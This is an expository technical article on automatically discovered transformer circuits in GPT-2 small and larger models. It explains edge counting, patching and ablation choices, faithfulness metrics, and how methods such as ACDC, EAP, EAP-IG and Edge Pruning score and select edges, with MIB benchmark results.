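# Redundant edges and aggregation in automatically discovered transformer circuits

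## Transformer circuits and what makes an edge redundant

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. In circuit analysis, one of its main methods, a researcher picks a narrow task, draws the network as a graph of components joined by connections called edges, and looks for the small part of the graph, called the circuit, that accounts for the behaviour on that task. Finding the first circuits in language models took a great deal of manual inspection. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) replaced some of that work with an algorithm. Automated searches often return hundreds of edges, and it is not obvious that the model needs all of them or that an explanation has to list each one.

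Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. Much circuit research still uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses it because no other model works with all the earlier discovery methods.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual test task, indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", because the correct answer is the name that appears only once. A transformer computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it might produce next, and Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one.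 Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

### The residual stream

GPT-2 small turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, that encodes the token and its position. The vector then passes through 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP).

An attention head moves information between positions. For position $i$ it computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to $i$, and its output is

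$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model learned in training. The weights come from matching a query vector at $i$ against a key vector at each $j$. In the example sentence, a few late heads that Wang and colleagues call Name Mover Heads do this at the final "to". They place most of their weight on "Mary" (0.59 on average over the dataset) and copy that name towards the output. An MLP, by contrast, works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix.

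None of these components overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream, a description that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes the stream after $\ell$ blocks as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

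with $h_0$ the embedding. Each $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is itself the sum of 12 head outputs. So the input to any component is a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for every component that ran before it. Chen and colleagues state the rule that turns this into a graph: where a function takes a sum, $f(a+b)$, draw one edge from $a$ to $f$ and another from $b$ to $f$. A head in the last block therefore has an edge straight from every head in the first block, although ten blocks lie between them.

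Each component's output is added to a total that later components read, so the graph has an edge from each component to every later one, whether or not anything useful passes along it. The model's code computes this total without computing the edges separately. This is one source of the surplus edges in circuit discovery, and a search has to discard nearly all the edges in the graph.

An operation called layer normalisation rescales the stream before a component takes it in. For a fixed input, this is close to multiplying by a single number, which is why Barez and colleagues leave it out of the equation. But that number depends on the whole stream, so changing one term also slightly changes the strength of all the others.

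### Counting the edges

Number the blocks of GPT-2 small from 0 to 11. A head in block $b$ can receive from the embedding and from the 13 components of each earlier block, which makes $1 + 13b$ sources. It takes them in three times over, once each for its query, its key and its value, and a researcher can change one of the three inputs while leaving the other two alone. With 12 heads in a block, $36 \times (1 + 13b)$ edges run into the heads of block $b$. Over all blocks:

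$$\sum_{b=0}^{11} 36\,(1+13b) = 36 \times (12 + 13 \times 66) = 36 \times 870 = 31{,}320.$$

An MLP has a single input. It receives edges from the same sources as the heads in its block and also from those 12 heads, which run first, so MLP $b$ has $13 + 13b$ incoming edges and the 12 MLPs together have 1,014. The output receives edges from the embedding, all 144 heads and all 12 MLPs, which adds 157. The total is 32,491. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, got this figure from both the software and the formula. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) groups the edges differently, with 28,512 running from one head to another, but reaches the same total.

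Other ways of representing the same model as a graph give very different edge counts. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) counts 2,041 edges, which is the total if all the heads in a block share a single input (870 + 1,014 + 157). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) counts 10,296. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position, and its graph for IOI sentences has about 590,000 edges. A circuit of 500 edges would be about a quarter of the smallest of these graphs and less than a thousandth of the largest.

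The description of a circuit also depends on whether its units are heads or edges. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit they found by hand as 26 attention heads in 7 classes. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran that circuit edge by edge in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, where it had 963 edges.

### Clean and corrupted inputs, and patching

To find out whether an edge matters, researchers change what passes along it and observe the output. They usually start from two prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, as the sentence about Mary and John does. The corrupted prompt keeps the form but removes what the task depends on. For example, "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to" has three different names, so no answer is right.

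Activation patching runs the model on one prompt, stores its internal values, then runs it on the other prompt and overwrites some values with the stored ones. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run. If "Mary" is then no longer more likely than "John", the patched part was necessary. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run. If this makes "Mary" more likely than "John" again, the patched part was sufficient.

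Noising and denoising results don't imply each other. If component C needs both A and B, like an AND gate, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing. If C needs only one of the two, like an OR gate, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising A alone does nothing because B still works. A search that noises one component at a time will therefore miss both A and B.

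One can patch a node or an edge. Patching a node changes what every later component receives. For head 9.9, one of the Name Movers (block 9, head 9, counting from zero), that means 76 edges at once. Patching an edge changes only what one input of one later component receives. In symbols, the input to a reader $v$ becomes

$$\sum_u \left[\, m_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - m_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right],$$

where $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its stored value from the corrupted run, and $m_{uv}$ is 1 for an edge one keeps and 0 for an edge one patches. Setting $m$ to 1 on a circuit's edges and 0 everywhere else runs the circuit alone. The components inside it still compute normally, but on partly altered inputs.

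Interchange ablation, also called resampling, takes the replacement value from one other prompt, such as the corrupted prompt above. Zero ablation uses zeros instead, and mean ablation uses the average value over a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suggested that this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average as a constant offset. They used means over three-name sentences from the same template. Averaging removes the information that varies between these sentences and keeps what they share.

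The choice of ablation partly determines what the task is. All the sentences call for a name at the end, so mean or interchange ablation leaves in place the components that make the model produce a name rather than, for example, a verb. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that under zero ablation the circuit has to include these components. The corrupted prompt also affects what the task is. If it ends with "Mary gave a drink to", both names remain and only their roles swap, so patching finds the components that track who gives and who receives, but not those that only detect a repeated name, since a name repeats in both versions.

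### Faithfulness, completeness and overlap

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Wang and colleagues compared logit differences. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87%. A common variant also subtracts the score of an empty circuit, one with every component ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

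$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the full model and $m$ is the logit difference. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and values above 1 or below 0 are possible. Conmy and colleagues instead used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two probability distributions over all next tokens.

The faithfulness score depends heavily on how it is measured. When Miller and colleagues tested the 87% circuit by ablating edges instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, the choice of ablation can even reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits that four discovery methods had produced. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL faithfulness agreed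 less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. They measured that agreement under interchange ablation too, so the conflict is between two reasonable scores, neither of which directly shows the model's mechanism. It is still a good reason not to read much into a small difference in faithfulness.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave things out. Imagine a model with two separate routes to the answer, either of which is enough. One route alone is perfectly faithful, yet the model uses both. Completeness asks whether the circuit contains everything that matters. Wang and colleagues formalised it with a family of knockouts: for every subset $K$ of the circuit $C$, removing $K$ should do the same to the circuit as to the full model $M$, so that

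$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small, where $F$ is the average logit difference. In the two-route example, let $K$ be the whole of the first route. The circuit is now empty and fails, while the model carries on with the second route, and the gap exposes the omission. There are exponentially many subsets to try. Random ones suggested that the IOI circuit was complete, but a greedy search found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A cheaper and weaker test makes a single cut: remove the circuit's edges, keep all the rest, and check that the behaviour fails.

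Researchers usually compare two circuits by intersection over union (IoU), the number of edges they share divided by the number found in either. Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both scored 100% on the task. They share 96 edges out of 2,351, an IoU of 4.1%. Random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, an IoU of 1.9%, so the overlap is about twice the chance level but still very low.

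Overlap with a manually found circuit is weak evidence of how well a circuit works. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), one automatically found circuit contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit but had a faithfulness of 0%.

### Three senses of "redundant"

Papers on circuits use "redundant" for several different situations, and there are no established terms for telling them apart. Inert, replaceable and groupable are working names for three of them.

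An inert edge has no effect on the task, whichever other edges are present. Most of the 32,491 edges are presumably inert, or nearly so, for the sentence about Mary and John. But whether an edge is inert depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues show this with a miniature transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. The only information the model uses from one of its edges is token position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so interchange ablation preserves this information and the edge looks inert. Zero ablation removes it, and the edge becomes essential. Conmy and colleagues searched with interchange ablation but counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, and their algorithms seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues scored the algorithms against the circuit that matches interchange ablation, all three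 recovered it perfectly.

A replaceable edge carries information the task uses, but another edge or route can also supply it, as in an OR gate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. If patching a single edge changes nothing, the edge may be either inert or replaceable. Deleting edges together can distinguish the two, because the behaviour survives the loss of any number of inert edges but breaks when a replaceable edge is deleted along with its substitute.

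Whether a component is replaceable has to be tested separately, and not every component is. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the whole circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things, then running the same search on the remaining graph. In four models, the second search recovered almost nothing. This is evidence against a compact backup circuit, though the search could have missed a more spread-out one.

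Groupable edges make the same kind of contribution, so a single description could cover them all. In the IOI circuit, four S-Inhibition Heads feed the queries of three Name Mover Heads through 12 edges. These edges can be described together as steering the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John". Grouping them shortens the description but doesn't imply that any can be deleted, because each may add its own share of the effect.

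The labels can overlap. The Name Mover Heads do the same job, which makes their edges groupable, and the backup heads make those edges replaceable as well. Some uses of "redundant" fit none of the three labels neatly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) calls a component redundant if one can remove it after strengthening another. Removal alone would do damage, so the component is not inert. Groupable is probably the nearest match, since a stronger copy of one contribution makes up for the loss of the other. The paper warns that such rescaling can also hide cases where a component carries several unrelated signals.

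### Three uses of "aggregation"

"Aggregation" causes similar trouble. Often it means averaging over data, as when a researcher measures an edge's effect on many IOI sentences and keeps the mean. The mean can hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found single prompts on which the IOI circuit's score reached tens of thousands of percent. The order of operations also matters. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gave substantially higher scores than calculating one percentage from the averaged logit differences.

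Aggregation can also mean treating several edges or components as one unit when describing a circuit, as with the 7 classes that cover 26 heads. This grouping changes what a person has to read but not what the model computes.

An attention head aggregates vectors across token positions. The sum $\sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$ is a weighted average of the vectors $x_j$, multiplied by the matrix $W_V$. The weights $A_{ij}$ depend on the input through the query and the key. If the weights are held fixed, the head's output is linear in the vectors $x_j$, and the contributions that arrive through its value edges add up, apart from the effect of layer normalisation. Query and key edges change the weights. At the end of the example sentence, a Name Mover Head includes the vector at "Mary" in its average, and the S-Inhibition Heads affect how much weight that vector gets.

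## How discovery methods score and select edges

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, too many to test every subset, so each discovery method relies on some approximation. Most methods first score each edge by importance, then use the scores to select a set of edges that connects the input to the output. Either step can leave unnecessary edges in the circuit or drop necessary ones.

### ACDC: testing edges one at a time

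Conmy and colleagues named their 2023 algorithm ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it patches the incoming edges one by one with values from the corrupted prompt and measures the effect on the output. If $M$ is the full model and $H$ is what remains of the graph at that point, ACDC removes edge $e$ for good when

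$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. The edges that survive are the circuit, so ACDC needs no separate selection stage. The price is one run of the model per edge, on every prompt.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage. The outcome can also depend on the order in which ACDC tests edges, because each removal changes the graph used for later tests. If either of two edges is enough without the other, ACDC deletes the one it tests first. Conmy and colleagues worked through the model from later components to earlier ones, and on one task the order affected their results.

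Conmy and colleagues' best-known result is for the Greater-Than task, in which the model should continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Using 100 prompts and a threshold of 0.01585, ACDC kept 68 edges. All 68 belong to the circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they cover all five of its component types. The manual circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction, so ACDC left out about three quarters of them. Some of the omitted edges may well have been surplus, since Conmy and colleagues suspect that manual circuits contain extra edges.

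The 68-edge run was one good result from a setting that did poorly overall. It used the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones instead of KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues compared settings by varying the threshold and computing the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the method separates the manual circuit's edges perfectly from the rest and about 0.5 if it chooses at random. On Greater-Than, ACDC scored 0.853 with KL divergence and only 0.461 with the probability difference, although their cautious way of joining the points on the curve lowers such scores.

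The threshold matters as much as the metric. On IOI, $\tau = 0.0575$ gave a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 in the manual circuit. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.00398 gave a circuit with 443 edges. This larger circuit included the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the correct name, but also several heads that the manual analysis had not described.

### EAP: estimating all the effects at once

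Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the thousands of separate tests with an estimate from gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the output measure changes as an internal value changes. Multiplying it by the change that patching would make gives a straight-line prediction of the effect. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the score in edge attribution patching (EAP) is

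$$s_{uv} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(x).$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss at the receiver's input, taken on the clean prompt. The loss is usually minus the logit difference. A positive score then predicts that patching the edge would hurt performance, and a negative score predicts that patching it would help.

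The method takes little compute because the receiver's input is a sum. A small change to that sum has the same effect whichever sender it comes from, so the same gradient applies to every edge into $v$. Two forward passes give the outputs of every sender and one backward pass gives every gradient, which is enough to score all 32,491 edges.

EAP's predictions can be poor. Syed and colleagues tested them on the Docstring task, in which a four-layer model without MLPs completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of its next argument. The model is small enough that they could patch every edge and measure its true effect. EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, so a true effect was typically about half the predicted one. For the most extreme edges, the true effect levelled off as the value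 moved towards its corrupted version, while EAP's linear estimate kept growing.

Even so, EAP recovered the manual circuits for IOI and Greater-Than better than ACDC did. EAP can find the important edges without scoring every edge accurately, as long as the important ones stand out. On IOI, only six edges outside the manual circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. But this comparison measures overlap with the manual circuits, not faithfulness. Syed and colleagues also found that running ACDC on the edges EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone, and they recommended this combination.

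### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient

The gradient at the clean prompt can be zero even when patching has a large effect. Suppose the output measure rises with slope 1 in a value $t$ until $t = 0.5$ and is flat after that. The clean value of $t$ is 1 and the corrupted value is 0. Patching lowers the measure by 0.5, but the gradient at $t = 1$ is zero, so EAP predicts no effect. Averaging the gradients at $t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8$ and $1$ instead gives a predicted drop of 0.4.

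*Have Faith in Faithfulness* builds this averaging into EAP. The technique, called integrated gradients, comes from earlier work on which input tokens matter to a prediction. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) blends the token embeddings of the corrupted prompt $x'$ and the clean prompt $x$ in $T$ steps:

$$s_{uv} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{T}(x - x')\right).$$

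With $T = 1$, this is EAP. The paper uses $T = 5$, which takes five forward and backward passes and is about five times slower than EAP. Averaging also allows KL divergence to be used as the loss. EAP cannot use it because the divergence between the model and itself is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so the gradient there is zero.

On six tasks with GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits. The gap was wide on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP scored the essential edge from the embedding to the first MLP too low, and its circuits had no faithfulness below a nominal size of 1,000 edges. On IOI, both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with the logit difference as the loss, while circuits built from true patching effects passed 0.8.

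The details of the averaging seem to matter little, since a simpler version that uses only the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well on five of the six tasks. EAP-IG's advantage over EAP is that it ranks the few dozen most important edges better. It does not estimate individual effects much more accurately.

EAP-IG became the usual starting point for later work and a baseline for newer scoring methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, a direct replacement for integrated gradients, on Llama 3.1 8B and reports that it works well for edges between heads and MLPs. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns the scores through training. Its component rankings differ from those of older methods mainly in where the MLPs rank.

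### Edge Pruning: learning a mask over all edges

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as if all the others were intact. In a small circuit, nearly all the others are patched. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead search for a set of edges that works well together. Ordinary edge patching uses a mask $m_{uv}$ that is 1 to keep an edge and 0 to patch it. Their method lets each $m_{uv}$ take any value in between, which blends the clean and corrupted values. The model's own weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

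$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{circuit}) + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2,$$

where $s$ is the share of edges removed so far and $t$ is a target that rises during training. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ also change during training, to keep up the pressure towards the target.

Masks that settled at 0.4 or 0.6 would not define a circuit. To push them to the ends of the range, each mask is random during training. The method draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

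$$q = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\right), \qquad m = \min(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,q - 0.1)),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\log\alpha$ is the quantity that training adjusts. Stretching the range slightly and then clipping it means that many draws land exactly on 0 or 1. After training, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns every mask into a plain yes or no. Each component also has a mask of its own, which can switch off all its outgoing edges together. Without these, Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching very small circuits.

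The comparison covered three of the methods, but not EAP-IG. It used IOI sentences from 30 templates and circuits that kept 3.4% of the edges. The times are for one H100 GPU.

| Method | Model runs | Time, 200 prompts | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge, for each prompt | 18,783 s | 0.92 |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward, for each prompt | 21 s | 3.47 |
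| EAP-IG | Five forward and backward passes, for each prompt | – | – |
| Edge Pruning | Training on about 96,000 prompts in total, with repeats if the dataset is smaller | 2,756 s | 0.25 |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, and the ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than that. The comparison favours Edge Pruning somewhat, because it trains on the KL divergence used as the score, which EAP cannot do. But the Edge Pruning circuits also had better logit differences. Edge Pruning's training length is fixed, so its running time barely grows with the dataset. With 100,000 prompts, it took 3,042 seconds and EAP took 12,260.

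Bhaskar and colleagues report circuits with less than half as many edges as earlier methods needed for the same faithfulness. The clearest case is again IOI with 30 templates, where an Edge Pruning circuit with 1.2% of the edges (roughly 400) was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2% (roughly 1,000). In this harder setting, more than half of ACDC's edges were surplus in the sense that a much smaller set could do as well, though that set need not be a subset of ACDC's. On IOI with a single template, and on a task about gendered pronouns, the methods were close except at the smallest circuit sizes.

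The method also works on bigger models. CodeLlama-13B has 3.87 million edges, and a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25% accuracy at judging whether expressions such as "(not False) and True" are true, compared with 89.25% for the full model. This run used 32 H100 processors, largely because the method has to store each component's output separately instead of a running total.

Later work tries to reduce the running time. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) use EAP to discard only the clearly unimportant edges, then run Edge Pruning on the rest, using EAP's scores to initialize the masks. On IOI with GPT-2 small, the hybrid took 1,579 seconds and Edge Pruning alone took 2,921, with almost the same KL divergence (0.188 and 0.190). Keeping many edges in the first step is important because EAP, when it had to produce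 a small circuit alone, dropped some of the S-Inhibition Heads, whose individual scores are low. The hybrid kept them. Gu and colleagues tested only this task and model.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) puts the masks on components instead of edges, from whole blocks down to single neurons, which needs at most a third of the memory. On IOI, its circuit left out half of the MLPs, while Edge Pruning's circuit used all 12. The node-pruned circuit answered correctly slightly more often (95.8% against 95.2%), but its behaviour was further from the model's (KL divergence of 0.466 against 0.169), perhaps partly because the training objective rewards correct answers as well as agreement with the model.

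### From scores to a circuit

EAP and EAP-IG rank edges but don't determine which ones make up the circuit. The simplest rule, which Syed and colleagues used, is to keep the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. Some of these edges may not lie on any path from the circuit's input to its output. If a head is in the circuit but none of its incoming edges are, it receives only corrupted values and produces its corrupted output, as if it had been left out. If none of its outgoing edges are in the circuit, its output has no effect. A clean-up step therefore deletes the edges attached to such heads, and repeats until no such heads remain. This leaves the circuit's output unchanged under interchange ablation, but only approximately unchanged under mean ablation, because a head that receives average inputs need not produce its average output.

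On subject-verb agreement, the clean-up reduced circuits of a nominal 1,000 edges to 807 with EAP, 916 with EAP-IG and 970 with EAP-IG using KL divergence. It removed every edge from the EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* avoids part of this waste with a greedy rule. The circuit starts with only the output. Each step adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit, along with that edge's sender. Every edge therefore has a route to the output, though not necessarily from the input. These circuits were more faithful than those from the top-$k$ rule.

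A made-up example shows how much the choice of edges depends on the selection rule. Three heads, A, B and D, each read from the embedding E and write to the output O. The scores are 0.2 for E→A and 0.6 for A→O; 0.8 for E→B and 0.1 for B→O; and −0.4 for E→D and −0.7 for D→O. The circuit is allowed four edges.

| Rule | Edges chosen | After clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Top four, absolute scores | E→B, D→O, A→O, E→D | E→D, D→O |
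| Greedy, absolute scores | D→O, A→O, E→D, E→A | All four |
| Greedy, signed scores | A→O, E→A, B→O, E→B | All four |
| Largest total of absolute scores, all edges connected | E→B, B→O, E→D, D→O | All four |

The same six scores give four different circuits. The top-four rule leaves only the route through D, which works against the correct answer. The greedy rule with absolute scores misses the strong edge E→B because that edge reaches the output only through the weak edge B→O.

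The choice between absolute and signed scores depends on the purpose. Selecting edges by signed score leaves out components such as the Negative Name Mover Heads, so the circuit often performs the task better than the full model does. Selecting by absolute score keeps these components, which are part of how the model behaves.

### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built both purposes into their benchmark, MIB. It covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and school science questions from a test called ARC. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Instead of judging one circuit, MIB takes the faithfulness $f$ of circuits $C_k$ that keep a share $k$ of the edges, at sizes from 0.1% to 100%, and computes two areas:

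$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits are from the model's behaviour in either direction, and 0 is best. The benchmark's greedy selection uses signed scores for CPR and absolute scores for CMD.

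Both integrals give little weight to small circuits, because sizes below 1% of the edges make up only a hundredth of the range. If a method's circuits failed completely at sizes up to 1% and were perfect from 2% onwards, its CMD would still be only about 0.014. In GPT-2 small, 1% is 325 edges, about the size of circuit a person might hope to read. A good CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method can find such a circuit.

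Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a public competition on MIB, measured on a hidden test set. These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | MCQA, Qwen 2.5 | MCQA, Llama 3.1 | ARC easy, Llama 3.1 | ARC challenge, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
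| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – | – |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – | – |

EAP-IG is clearly better than EAP for IOI on the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. On Llama, it matches EAP or does worse. The version of EAP-IG that blends internal activations instead of input embeddings does especially badly on the science questions. So the advantage of integrated gradients on GPT-2 small does not carry over to every larger model and task.

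The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning run that starts from EAP-IG's scores. It had the best CPR for IOI on GPT-2 small, 2.43 against 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so the ensemble's circuits give the correct name a far larger advantage over the wrong one than the model does. Such circuits are useful for finding the parts that help with the task, but they don't accurately describe the model.

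MIB also includes a small model trained to implement a known IOI circuit. The score is again the area under the ROC curve. EAP-IG with blended activations reached 0.81, EAP 0.73, and EAP-IG with blended inputs 0.71. These methods' rankings contain many errors even when the correct circuit is known.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) developed the improved edge selection in the last row, described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They keep EAP-IG's scores but change the steps after scoring in three ways.

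They start from the fact that an edge's score depends on which prompts go into the average. Across ten random samples from the same IOI dataset, 9.1% of GPT-2 small's edges with non-negligible scores were positive in some samples and negative in others. To filter out such edges, they use bootstrapping: they draw ten new datasets from the original with replacement, score every edge on each, and keep an edge only if the interval

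$$\mu_e \pm z\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

lies entirely beyond a threshold, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. This filter is more lenient than it looks. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples is already an estimate of the uncertainty in the average score, and dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about three times too narrow.

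Their other two changes affect how the remaining edges are chosen. One reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fills the rest by absolute score. The other replaces the greedy rule with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of at most $k$ edges with the largest total score, as in the last row of the made-up example.

The gains were mostly small. On the public test set for IOI with GPT-2 small, CMD improved from 0.0308 to 0.0294. CPR for IOI on Qwen 2.5 improved more, from 2.27 to 2.51. On the validation data, bootstrapping improved CPR in all six model-task combinations, but it worsened CMD for IOI on Qwen 2.5 from 0.025 to 0.285. The combined method failed on the colour questions with Llama 3.1, where its CMD was 0.45.

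The optimiser found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the greedy rule did, yet the circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores themselves are the weak point. Another reason to expect little improvement is that adding up scores assumes each edge contributes the same amount whichever other edges are present, which is often false in a transformer.

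### Do circuits reproduce the model's errors?

A circuit that explains the model should also make the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this in September 2026. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. For each circuit, they counted how often it chose the same name as the model, separately for prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. These are the results with mean ablation:

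| Circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The manual circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 on average logit difference, yet it gives the correct name in about 85% of the cases where the model does not. The three automatic methods used KL divergence as their objective, which counts the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, but the model erred on only about 1% of the prompts. EAP-IG did best, perhaps because its circuit is so large. For both EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest circuit they tested that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 under interchange ablation. The EAP-IG circuit contained a fifth of the model's edges, about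 25 times as many as the Edge Pruning circuit.

The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce them less well than correct answers. On the harder ARC questions, the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 was wrong on 38% of the prompts used for discovery, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of its correct choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Errors may also be harder to match because they tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can flip. Comparing only prompts with similar margins shrank several of the gaps on ARC, but a gap remained for every IOI circuit.

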